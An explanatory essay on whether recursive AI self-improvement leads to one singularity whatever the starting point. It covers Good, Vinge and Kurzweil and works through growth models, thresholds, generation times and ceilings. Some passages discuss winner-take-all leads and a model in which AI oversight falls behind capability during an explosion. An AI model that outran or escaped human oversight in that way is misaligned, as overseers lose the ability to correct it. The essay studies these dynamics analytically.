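# Does advanced AI lead to the same singularity from any starting point?

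## What the claim says and where it comes from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines smarter than people drive change too fast and too strange for present expectations to hold. Some people who expect it also believe that self-improving machines will end up in the same place whichever company or country builds them first, and whatever the earliest systems are like. They see the singularity as an attractor, a term from dynamics for a state that a system moves toward from many different starting points, as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. For AI, the starting points, or initial conditions, are which systems exist, who owns them and what goals they have.

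Four terms recur throughout the debate. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. A modest example is an AI finding a faster way to multiply matrices, which takes up most of the computing in AI training, and so making its successors cheaper to train. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay on the mathematics of the subject, counts this among the small cases that have already happened. It applies the term to any such loop, even if people still do almost all the work or the gains soon dwindle.

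An *intelligence explosion* is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by recursive self-improvement. For example, one generation of AI might take a year to build, the next six months, and the one after that three. *Superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, from chemistry to negotiation. A program that beats every chess grandmaster does not qualify, because chess is all it can do. *Takeoff* is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to superintelligence. It would be fast if a laboratory went from an AI as good as its own researchers to a superintelligence in two months, and slow if this took twenty years.

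### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of the mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs as we know them could not go on. His account of the conversation is one sentence long and doesn't mention thinking machines. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term that any mathematician would have known. In complex analysis, it is a point near which a function does not settle toward any value but comes arbitrarily close to every value. Ulam didn't indicate whether von Neumann meant the phrase in this strict sense, which is nearly the opposite of a fixed destination.

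Alan Turing and I. J. Good introduced machines into the argument. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Turing as saying in 1951 that machines, once they had begun to think, would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Good, a statistician, gave the idea its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

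Good's "unquestionably" is the weak point. The premise that a machine can design a better machine doesn't establish how much better the new one would be, or whether each round would bring a larger or smaller gain than the last. Good's most famous line also says that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The first machine may or may not be docile, so even in the founding statement of the idea, the outcome depends on where the process starts.

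Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, combined von Neumann's word with Good's mechanism. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls a 1983 piece for *Omni* magazine his "first in-print fling" at the subject. That piece, as excerpted in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*, describes a transition as impenetrable as the knotted space-time inside a black hole. Most later discussion traces back to *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), an essay he wrote for a NASA-sponsored symposium. In it, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

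Vinge spent much of the essay arguing that the singularity will come. He listed four routes to it: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Having several routes was a reason for confidence, since one might succeed where another failed. But he also took seriously the possibility that all of them would fail. If each neuron does far more computing than most researchers assumed, the hardware of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In that case, he wrote, performance curves would flatten in the early 2000s, leaving the world with very powerful machines that would never "wake up". He therefore concluded only that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because every advance in automation brings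 a competitive advantage.

Vinge argued that nobody can prevent the singularity or confine the machines, but he also wrote that people are still the initiators and have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", so that things may happen in ways less hostile to them than others. He compared this to an avalanche, since even the largest is triggered by small things, though it may not be clear beforehand which nudge is the right one. He proposed making people smarter with better tools, alongside the work on AI. In the magazine version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), he admitted that he had hoped to find clearly safer approaches and had found mainly more options, some of them "a little scary", because amplifying individual humans creates "a rather sinister elite".

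In the same essay, Vinge asked what people would want if they could shape the singularity as they liked. He answered that humans should become their own successors and treat kindly those who chose to stay as they were. He thought even that future would be essentially strange, with minds that merge, copy themselves and outgrow what they once were. Vinge thus expected some features of life after the singularity to appear on every path, but held that whether people survive to see it, and on what terms, depends on the starting point.

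The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a wide public with *The Singularity Is Near*. Its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), describes a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil's evidence was a set of historical curves. He estimated that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would see about twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of its opening years. He dated the singularity to 2045. In the strongest language of destiny in the early literature, he wrote that intelligence will spread out from Earth until it saturates the matter of the universe, and he called this the universe's "ultimate destiny". Yet he also wrote that the singularity will amplify people's power to act on their destructive inclinations, "so its full story has not yet been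 written". When he quoted Good's line about the last invention, he put a full stop just before Good's condition that the machine be docile.

### What "singularity" means

These writers used "singularity" in different senses. *Models of singularity* (2011) collects the senses found in the literature, from accelerating growth and self-improving technology to a horizon beyond which we can't predict. Three of these senses matter here because the answer to whether all paths could lead to one singularity is different for each.

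The word "singularity" can mean a limit to prediction, as it did for Vinge in 1983. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the dangers of AI, calls this the "event horizon" school. Yudkowsky (2007) stated its strong form with a chess example: to know where the computer Deep Blue will move, you would have to play as well as it does. Anyone who holds this strictly cannot also hold that every path leads to the same end, since that is a prediction about what comes after the singularity. A weaker version allows such a prediction, just as a spectator who cannot guess one of Deep Blue's moves may still be sure that it will win.

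In Good's sense, a singularity is runaway growth in intelligence. Yudkowsky compares it to nuclear fission that has gone critical, with each improvement leading, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, until intelligence far above the human level runs into physical limits. This definition includes a mechanism that evidence can count for or against.

Mathematicians use the word for a quantity that grows past every finite value before some fixed date, a finite-time singularity. The usual model of self-improvement sets the speed of progress by the level already reached:

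dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is the capability of AI, k is a positive constant and r expresses how strongly capability feeds back into progress. With r equal to 1, A grows exponentially and is finite at every date. With r above 1, A grows without limit as a finite date approaches. The shrinking generations in the earlier example also reach infinity in a finite time. If the first generation takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years, because 12 + 6 + 3 + … adds up to 24 months. Nobody expects AI capability to actually become infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the infinity as physicists often do, as a sign that something left out of the model must take over before that date. Kurzweil's singularity is different, since he says that his growth rates remain finite but are so steep that they look vertical.

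Yudkowsky complained that people mix these ideas although their strong forms conflict. For example, a forecast that extends today's trend in computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both the claim that nothing after that arrival is predictable and the claim that progress will then be much faster.

The mixture persists in how industry leaders talk. *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, August 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had both said the world was already in the singularity, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed it in the "foothills". Axios defines the singularity as the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution, which is a much weaker condition than Good's or Vinge's. By then AI had begun to automate parts of AI research, and Anthropic said that its model Claude was helping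 to build more powerful AI. People still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure, so AI research was not fully automated. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, thinks that even full automation probably would not set off an intelligence explosion, according to an interview reported by Wiblin (2026).

In 1873, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell used almost the same word for nearly the opposite idea. In a talk at Cambridge, *Essay on Determinism and Free Will*, he called a system stable if an infinitely small change in its present state makes only an infinitely small difference later, and unstable if such a change can make a finite difference in a finite time. He called the places where instability appears singular points. His examples include a rock that frost has loosened and left balanced on a mountainside,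 a spark that sets a forest alight, and a word that starts a war. Another is a watershed, where an imperceptible deviation decides which of two valleys one goes down. Maxwell thought such points were rare, which is why prediction works most of the time. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* applies his idea to AI and concludes that people must act before the process passes beyond human influence.

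### Three claims in one

A bowl and a watershed look like rival pictures, but one object can fit both. Maxwell's rock is going to fall. If the two valleys are equally deep, it will also come to rest at the same height whichever way it goes. Which valley it lies in at the end may still depend on a breath of wind. The claim that AI leads to the same singularity from any starting point has the same three parts:

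1. *Arrival.* The event comes on every path, whoever leads the development of AI and however it begins.
2. *Capability.* Every path ends at the same level of capability, for instance because the same physical limits stop every intelligence explosion.
3. *Goals and power.* Every path ends with the same goals in force and the same people or machines in control.

Each part of the claim can be true while another is false. For example, different governments might build the first superintelligence in two possible histories, and both systems might improve until they reach physical limits. If one system obeys a small military junta and the other answers to an elected parliament, the histories match in arrival and capability but differ in almost everything people would care about. Alternatively, AI might reach the same maximum capability on every path, a little below human ability. The claim about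 capability would then be true, but the claim about arrival would be false, since machines smarter than people would never appear.

The founding texts support the three versions of the claim very unevenly. Vinge and Kurzweil both argued for arrival, and Kurzweil's prediction that intelligence will saturate the universe is also a claim about final capability. But the early writers oppose the version about goals and power. Vinge wrote that people have the freedom to set initial conditions, and Kurzweil that the singularity's full story had not yet been written. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones and asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

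Some people infer from the claim that if the outcome is fixed, the danger must lie in the period before it, when wars, accidents or misuse could occur. Good's paper opens with a related idea, that human survival depends on building the machine *early*. The inference does not follow just because superintelligence arrives on every path, since it could be friendly on some and lethal on others, and the largest risk may then come during the transition or afterward. Even all three parts of the claim together would not establish the inference, because the fixed outcome could be a disaster, in which case the period before it would be the safe one.

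The inference also has an internal tension. The worst thing that could happen on the way to the singularity is a catastrophe that ends technological civilisation, which would prevent the singularity from ever arriving. Someone who fears the approach because of such a catastrophe has to read "every path" as "every path that civilisation survives".

People who try to influence the outcome generally assume that it is not predetermined. Yudkowsky's organisation, then called the Singularity Institute, wrote that if it were, "there would be no point in trying to intervene". Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes choices such as what rights digital beings should have and who gets the resources of space as "forks in the road". According to the paper, these choices will have to be faced during the explosion, at a speed human institutions were not designed for.

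## How much the starting point matters in models of self-improvement

Whether a fire in damp wood survives can depend on its starting size. A small flame can't dry the wood around it and goes out. A larger flame dries its own fuel and spreads until it reaches the size that the person adding logs can sustain. Every fire that starts above a critical size ends at this steady size, so the steady fire is an attractor. The set of starting points that lead to an attractor is its *basin of attraction*. The steady fire's basin contains every flame above the critical size, and all smaller flames lead to a second attractor, the dead fire. The dead fire is also an *absorbing state*, one that a system cannot leave, because cold ash does not relight itself. The steady fire is not absorbing, since heavy rain can still put it out.

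In these terms, AI reaches a singularity from any starting point only if the basin of runaway growth covers every starting point. Mathematical models can test this. Most of them reduce AI to a single number, its capability, and so leave out its goals. But they show when growth has to run away, and how one project's lead over another changes along the way.

### Three kinds of growth from one equation

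The usual model of self-improvement, as described above, is dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is capability. To see what the exponent means, suppose that AI becomes twice as capable. If progress then goes exactly twice as fast, r is 1. If it goes less than twice as fast, perhaps because researchers have used up the easy ideas, r is below 1. If it goes more than twice as fast, r is above 1. The solutions are:

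r = 1: A(t) = A₀eᵏᵗ

r ≠ 1: A(t) = [A₀¹⁻ʳ + (1 − r)kt]^(1/(1 − r))

Here A₀ is the capability at the start and t is the number of years since then.

With r between 0 and 1, the term containing kt grows steadily and eventually becomes much larger than the term containing A₀. Capability keeps rising but never reaches infinity in finite time, and the proportional effect of the starting point shrinks toward zero. With r equal to 1, A₀ multiplies the exponential, so a system that starts 10 percent higher stays 10 percent higher.

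With r above 1, the term containing kt is negative, and the bracket shrinks until it reaches zero. Since the bracket now has a negative exponent, capability becomes infinite at that moment, which is

t* = 1/[(r − 1)kA₀ʳ⁻¹]

This date is finite for every positive A₀, however small, so in this model every start leads to a singularity, and the starting point changes only the date.

The date can be very far off, though. With r = 2 and k = 0.1 per year, a project that starts at 1 blows up in ten years, and one that starts at 0.001 takes ten thousand. The wait is also long when the exponent r is close to 1. From a start of 1, it is a hundred years if r is 1.1 and a thousand if r is 1.01. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for someone who does not know the exponent and gives some weight to values just above 1. Even if this person learns that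 an explosion is certain, the very long waits in the borderline cases make the expected wait infinite, so that certainty can be useless for planning.

### Two projects, one slightly ahead

Consider two AI projects that obey the same equation with k = 0.1 per year. One starts at a capability of 1 and the other at 1.1. After nine years they stand as follows:

| Exponent | Project starting at 1 | Project starting at 1.1 | Ratio |
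|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 2.10 | 2.25 | 1.07 |
| r = 1 | 2.46 | 2.71 | 1.10 |
| r = 2 | 10 | 110 | 11 |

With r = 0.5, the ratio keeps shrinking toward 1 and is below 1.02 after a century. With r = 2, the leading project reaches infinity after about 9.1 years, when the trailing project has reached only 11. The trailing project reaches infinity at ten years.

A proportional lead widens whenever the percentage growth rate rises with capability. This happens with r = 2, where a project at level 1 grows by 10 percent a year and a project at level 1.1 by 11 percent. With r = 1 both grow at 10 percent, so the ratio between them stays the same. With r = 0.5 the leader grows at only 9.5 percent while the other project still grows at 10 percent, so the proportional lead shrinks.

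The lead in time is nearly the same in all three cases. The trailing project reaches each level a fixed period after the leader, between 10.9 and 11.7 months depending on the exponent. The cases differ in how much the leader grows during that period. With r = 2, most of the divergence comes very late, and the ratio is still only 1.2 at year five and 1.8 at year eight. If a ceiling stopped both projects at a capability of 5, the ratio would never exceed about 1.5, and the trailing project would catch up eleven months after the leader stopped.

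The stronger the feedback that makes a runaway process certain, the more a small initial difference between projects affects who is in front when it happens. This is a problem for the argument that the starting point doesn't matter because a runaway process is coming. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists this effect among the dangers of recursive self-improvement, because widening the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, applies the same arithmetic to national economies. Countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes, but if growth speeds up as economies get larger, the leader could eventually produce more than 99 percent of world output. Forethought's summary adds that this would happen only if the leading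 country tried hard to bring it about.

Some statements of this worry go further than the mathematics supports. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", according to which the first actor to automate AI research can turn even a small lead into an insurmountable one, because progress would then be "exponentially compounding". But if both actors grow exponentially at the same rate, a small lead stays proportionally small. The lead does widen while only the first actor has automated and is growing at the faster rate. Suppose that automation raises the growth rate tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per year. An eleven-month lead, which was a 10 percent advantage before automation, becomes a factor of about 2.6 once both actors have automated, and then stays at 2.6. Whether that is enough for dominance depends on what the leader can do with it. The lead can keep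 growing without limit only if growth is faster than exponential.

### Luck can outweigh a head start

The smooth equation leaves out chance. Li and colleagues replace it with a process in which improvements arrive at random times and each multiplies capability by some factor. When the exponent on capability is above 1, the next improvement tends to come sooner. They prove that the threshold is still 1. Above it an explosion is certain, and otherwise it is impossible, however the sizes of the improvements vary, so chance affects only when an explosion happens. The proof assumes that improvements are independent of each other and that none reduces capability, so it does not guarantee an explosion if projects can suffer serious setbacks.

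The date of the explosion varies a great deal. In the paper's illustration, which the researchers say is not a forecast, the exponent is 1.39, every improvement doubles capability, and the first improvement takes 4.5 months on average. The explosion comes after 19 months on average, with a 5 percent chance that it comes within 10 months and a 5 percent chance that it takes more than 32.

Starting with 10 percent more capability brings the average date of the explosion forward by only about three weeks. If two projects have independent luck, the one with this head start is only slightly more likely than not to explode first. Luck matters less when progress comes in smaller steps, because good and bad luck average out. If each improvement adds 5 percent instead of doubling capability, the leader comes first roughly 60 percent of the time. Under these assumptions, which project wins is highly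 *path-dependent*, meaning that chance events along the way can decide it, such as which laboratory happens to have a good idea in the first few months.

Li and colleagues also find that, in a separate model without randomness, the starting point does not affect what eventually happens to the ratio of oversight to capability. A project in this model gives a fixed share of its AI labour to oversight (aligning, monitoring and controlling AI) and the rest to capabilities. As the explosion approaches, the ratio falls to zero, grows without limit or settles at a fixed value, depending on how strong the returns to the two kinds of research are. The initial amount of oversight affects neither which of these happens nor the fixed value. Even the share of labour affects the limit only when the returns match exactly. If oversight research has much weaker returns, oversight eventually falls behind even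 in a project that starts with excellent oversight, although a good start may delay this.

### Starting below a threshold

All the equations so far have growth that is positive everywhere. Now suppose that a project with r = 2 also loses 10 percent of its capability each year, for example because its tools become obsolete and the people who understand them leave. The equation becomes

dA/dt = 0.1A² − 0.1A = 0.1A(A − 1)

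In this model, the starting point determines whether the singularity happens at all. The gains exceed the losses when capability is above 1, and the losses exceed the gains when it is below 1. A project that starts at 1.1 explodes after about 24 years, compared with 9.1 years without the losses. By the time it explodes, a project that started at 0.9 has fallen to 0.45, and it continues toward zero. A project at exactly 1 stays there until something disturbs it. As with the damp wood, there are two basins, and here the boundary between them is at 1.

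*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) examines what a system must be able to do for its self-improvement to compound rather than degenerate. One reason to doubt that AI has such a threshold is that people also do AI research, even when the machines are weak. Suppose that human researchers add 0.03 to capability every year, whatever its level. The losses exceed the gains from feedback by at most 0.025 a year, so growth is positive everywhere and the threshold disappears. The project that starts at 0.9 then explodes after about 23 years, and the one that starts at 1.1 after about 16. A project can be trapped below the threshold only if human research adds too little to carry it across, or if that research stops, as it might after a war or an economic collapse.

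The boundary may also depend on how much each improvement in AI contributes to later ones, rather than on a level of capability. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for AI progress, similar to the number of new infections each infected person causes in an epidemic. The number is χa/σ, where a is how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later AI research, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones over successive rounds of development, and below 1 its effects fade. In the basic model, more money or staff speeds up progress without changing this number.

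In this framework, AI's current capability is not enough to predict its path. Burtsev runs simulations that all start from the same capability and differ only in a, the strength of the feedback. For illustration, broadly human-level AI and superintelligence are set at 50 and 80 percent, respectively, of the highest capability that the current approach to AI allows. Without feedback, AI reaches these milestones after 24 and 96 years. With the strongest feedback tested, it reaches them after 4.5 and just under 5 years. In a middle case, the reproduction number rises only slightly above 1 and falls back well before the first milestone, but AI still reaches that milestone after 12.9 years because it keeps the progress made during the brief period of amplification. The parameters are illustrative, not estimates, so only the pattern matters, not the dates.

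Unlike the two-project example, Burtsev's model also lets projects learn from each other. When laboratories exchange improvements, the reproduction number of the whole network can exceed 1 even if each laboratory's own number is below 1. In one simulation, three laboratories that share freely produce the first superintelligence after 12.6 years. Three secretive laboratories, each with stronger internal feedback, take 16.5 years, and their capabilities diverge. So the starting conditions that matter include how laboratories are connected as well as how good their systems are.

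### A general test for a singularity

These examples are special cases of a test that Toby Ord sets out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Let the speed of progress be any function of capability, dA/dt = f(A). To gain a small amount of capability dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times over the whole climb gives the date of the singularity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

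A singularity occurs if f(A) is positive at every level from A₀ upward and this integral is finite. The integral is 10 years for f(A) = 0.1A² with a start of 1, as before, and 24 years for the threshold equation with a start of 1.1.

The starting point can affect whether a singularity happens only through the first condition, because growth may stop at some level above it. If growth is positive all the way up, whether the integral is finite depends only on how f behaves at extremely high capability, which is the same for every starting point. In models of this form, "from any starting point" therefore amounts to assuming that growth doesn't stop at any level.

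The test also identifies a kind of growth that the power law leaves out. If f(A) = A log A, growth is faster than exponential, but the integral is infinite, so there is no singularity at any date. Capability rises as an exponential of an exponential, and leads still widen. With dA/dt = 0.1A log A, projects that start at 2 and 2.2 reach about 1,000 and 2,600 after 23 years. A project can therefore get far ahead of its rivals without a mathematical singularity. Ord argues that this kind of growth becomes the normal case once a model includes generation time, the time one round of the improvement loop takes, because a singularity then requires that time to shrink toward zero.

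Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, look for conditions that engineers could check using records of electric power, data bandwidth and benchmark scores. In their framework, capability A blows up if, above some level, progress is always at least as fast as aAᵖ, where a is a positive constant and p is above 1. They rule out blow-up if progress never exceeds a bounded multiplier times some function of capability for which the integral above is infinite. Any feedback with an exponent of 1 or less meets this second condition.

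The researchers describe their conditions as necessary and sufficient, but some functions satisfy neither. One is A(log A)², which eventually falls below every power of A higher than 1 and yet, by Ord's test, leads to a singularity. The condition for blow-up also wrongly covers some projects that start below the level at which fast growth begins. In the threshold example, progress is at least 0.05A² for any capability above 2, which meets the condition with p = 2, but the project that starts at 0.9 never reaches 2. For starts below the fast region, the paper's formula for the latest possible date gives a negative number of years. A correct version would require growth to be positive between the starting point and the fast region, and would add the time needed to get there.

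Jafari and colleagues then add physical limits. A data centre has a maximum power supply, and its chips can move only so much data per second, which caps the computing that goes into improving AI. This cap rules out a singularity only if the capability gained from each unit of computing does not grow too quickly as AI improves. If better AI keeps finding more efficient algorithms, a singularity is still mathematically possible with a fixed power supply. The dispute is then about how far software can improve while the hardware stays fixed.

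### The choice of scale

Intelligence has no natural unit, and some of these results depend on how one measures it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the usual Elo scale. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure, based on the odds of winning, and on that measure they have improved exponentially. The choice of scale can likewise change whether AI progress is faster than exponential, but it doesn't change whether progress reaches a singularity, provided that the two scales always go to infinity together.

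A measure of a system can become infinite even though nothing dramatic has happened to it. For example, the average time a system works before it makes a mistake becomes infinite when its accuracy reaches 100 percent. Ord compares this to what physicists call a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from the choice of measure and disappears with a better one.

This is a problem for the practical test that Jafari and colleagues propose. They suggest tracking the percentage by which progress speeds up when capability rises by 1 percent, and treating a sustained figure above 1 as evidence of a coming singularity. They state that any increasing rescaling of the benchmark losses leaves this figure unchanged, but this is false. For the project with r = 2 that starts at 1, the figure is 2 throughout. If an observer records the logarithm of capability instead, the figure starts at 0 and does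 not pass 1 until year 6.3, although the singularity comes in year 10 on both scales.

Another problem with the capability scale that the same paper recommends is that capability on it can never go to infinity. The scale measures, in logarithms, how far a system's benchmark errors have fallen toward a floor that no system can beat, so a system whose error rate is 1.5 times the floor can gain at most 0.41 units. The only singularity still possible is another kind that the paper defines, in which the speed of progress becomes infinite at a finite level of capability.

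The size of a lead in capability also depends on the scale. At year nine in the example with r = 2, the leader is eleven times as capable as its rival, but only about twice as capable on a logarithmic scale. The lead in time is eleven months on every scale.

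## Why an explosion would stop, and whether always at the same level

In the growth equations in the previous section, every gain in capability feeds back into progress immediately. A real improvement loop has a delay, because someone has to design, train and test the next AI before it can help build its successor. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), Toby Ord works out how this delay, the generation time, affects a runaway process.

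Ord compares the loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the howl rises in steps of that length, which are too short to matter much. In AI research, a step can take seconds (rewriting the software around a fixed model), months (training a new model in a better way) or decades (replacing the machines that print today's chips).

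Consider again the project with r = 2 that starts at a capability of 1 and reaches infinity after ten years. Suppose that its gain of 0.1A² a year now arrives in one annual step:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + 0.1Aₙ²

Here Aₙ is capability after n rounds. It is only about 6 after ten years, then reaches about 16,000 in year 15 and 26 million in year 16. But it is finite at every date, because only finitely many rounds come before any date and each adds a finite amount. This would be true even if the formula for the gain grew faster, and it is true even though the doubling time shrinks toward zero. During year 16 capability doubles every five weeks on average, though each round still takes a year.

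### The two conditions for a singularity

To grow past every finite level before a fixed date, a project must complete infinitely many rounds before that date, so the rounds have to get shorter. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the capability that it adds. Ord proves that there is a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- *The Zeno condition:* the lengths of all the rounds, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, add up to a finite time. The name comes from the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes fit infinitely many steps into a finite journey.
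- *The boundlessness condition:* the gains, ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + …, eventually add up to more than any finite number.

A singularity requires the lengths of the rounds, Tₙ, to have a finite total (ΣTₙ < ∞) and the gains in capability, ΔAₙ, to have an infinite one (ΣΔAₙ = ∞). If the lengths have no finite total, only finitely many rounds are over by any date, so capability is still finite. If the gains have a finite total, capability never rises by more than that total. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds are over within a time ΣTₙ of the start, and capability has passed every level by then.

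Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Suppose that the nth round takes 1/n years. The length of each round shrinks toward zero, but the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … years, grows without limit. About 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years, and only finitely many rounds finish before any given date. So there is no singularity, even if every round multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current value.

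Suppose the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n¹·⁰¹ years, and adds only 1/n to capability. The rounds then take about 100.6 years in total and the gains have no finite sum, so there is a singularity. Yet by year 100 capability has risen by only about 500. Each round is already far shorter than the time light takes to cross an atomic nucleus, so the rest of the rise to infinity depends on rounds too short for any physical process to complete.

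### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, modelled an explosion of this kind in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He started from the price of computing, which was halving about every four years. He reasoned that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the price would halve every two years.

Ord uses a simplified version in which AI does all the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings finish within four years, so both conditions hold and there is a singularity.

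Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make a new chip. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, as before. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month, as does every later one. At the end of year 4 the researchers are 64 times as fast as at the start, instead of infinitely fast. Their speed then grows exponentially, doubling every month, and at the end of year 5 they are about 260,000 times as fast as at the start.

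The minimum doubling time also limits how much a lead is worth. Suppose a rival follows the same schedule six months behind. At the start, six months is a quarter of a doubling, so the leader is about 19 percent ahead. Once both projects double every month, six months is six doublings, and the lead stays at a factor of 64. With no minimum, the ratio would grow without limit as year 4 approached.

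Solomonoff's own equations also cover different starting budgets. Let c be the size of the computer science community, including AI, relative to its size at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, R the rate of spending on AI, and a a constant chosen to match the four-year halving:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

R is 1 if a year's spending, at the starting price, buys as much research ability as the whole human community has. For any positive R, c becomes infinite at a finite date. Solomonoff estimated that this would take 4.6 years for R = 1, 11.1 years for R = 0.1 and 21.5 years for R = 0.01. With a hundredth of the money, c therefore becomes infinite about 17 years later. But he did not take the infinity literally, and for R = 0.1 he predicted only that the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold.

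The roboticist Hans Moravec asked how much of this depends on optimistic assumptions. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, first assumed that every addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies computer speed, V, so that V = exp(W). Humans add knowledge at a steady rate and computers add it in proportion to their speed:

dW/dt = 1 + V

Knowledge grows almost linearly at first, because humans do nearly all the work, then accelerates to a singularity. Moravec called the assumption that speed grows exponentially with knowledge "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. He found that the singularity still occurs if speed rises only with the square of knowledge, but not if speed is proportional to knowledge. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) locates the boundary between these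 cases more precisely, using growth laws with logarithms like those in the previous section.

The same boundary appears when improvement comes in rounds. Suppose every round needs the same amount of work. If the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, the rounds shrink as 1/n, which is too slow to produce a singularity in finite time. If the nth generation is n² times as fast and the first round takes two years, a singularity comes after about 3.3 years.

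### From acceleration to a plateau

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops already take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the software that gives it tools and instructions. But that software is a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so the gains probably run out quickly unless the underlying model improves too. If there is a shortest possible round, and each round improves capability by a steady percentage, an explosion has up to four phases, which Ord numbers from 0:

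0. *Human speed.* People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially.
1. *Acceleration.* AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter. The growth rate itself rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
2. *Machine speed.* The rounds can't get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate than in phase 0.
3. *Plateau.* Capability nears a ceiling, and growth slows toward zero.

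If each round instead adds a fixed amount of capability, growth in phase 2 is linear. Phase 2 could also be brief. If capability doubled every month, a system with room to improve a trillionfold would reach its limit in 40 months.

The simplest equation with a plateau is the logistic, which subtracts a braking term from exponential growth:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

The braking term is negligible while A is small and cancels all growth when A reaches K, the ceiling. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, gives a possible reason for a curve like this. If the universe contains a finite number of useful facts, the remaining ones get harder to find as people discover more. The singularity would then be the short, steep middle of the curve, between almost no technology and nearly all of it.

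In the logistic equation, every project that starts between zero and the ceiling, K, ends at K. A leader gets near the ceiling first, and its rivals then catch up. This is the best mathematical argument that every path ends at the same level of capability, but it assumes that K is the same on every path.

### Which ceilings are the same on every path?

Ord lists six things that could stop an explosion. One is the limit of intelligence. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, could not forecast chaotic systems such as the weather far ahead, and could lose a game that put it at a large enough disadvantage. This limit comes from logic and physics, so it would be the same whoever built the AI. Ord objects that people often assume every explosion would reach this limit, and then reason about the resulting AI as if it were omniscient or perfectly rational.

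Physics also limits how much intelligence a given amount of matter and energy can support, and this limit is again the same for everyone. Sandberg cites a bound of about 10⁴³ bits on the information that a system with a mass of one kilogram and a radius of one metre can store. He also notes that even if a civilisation expands at the speed of light, the volume it reaches grows only with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential. The sun is one of about 200 billion stars in a galaxy about 100,000 light-years across, so an AI that needs many stars to reach its highest level will spend a very long time below that level.

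Still, individual AIs could have different limits even if civilisation as a whole always has the same one. Ten rival AIs that split the solar system would each have fewer resources than a single AI that owned all of it. How the resources are divided depends on what happened earlier.

The limits of hardware and algorithms depend more directly on the route taken. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of the best possible computer, and the best neural network may fall far short of the best program for the same chip. Today's leading AI companies all rely on neural networks running on silicon chips, so a different leader would probably face much the same limits. The limits could be different if history had diverged earlier, for example if another kind of computer had become standard in the 1960s.

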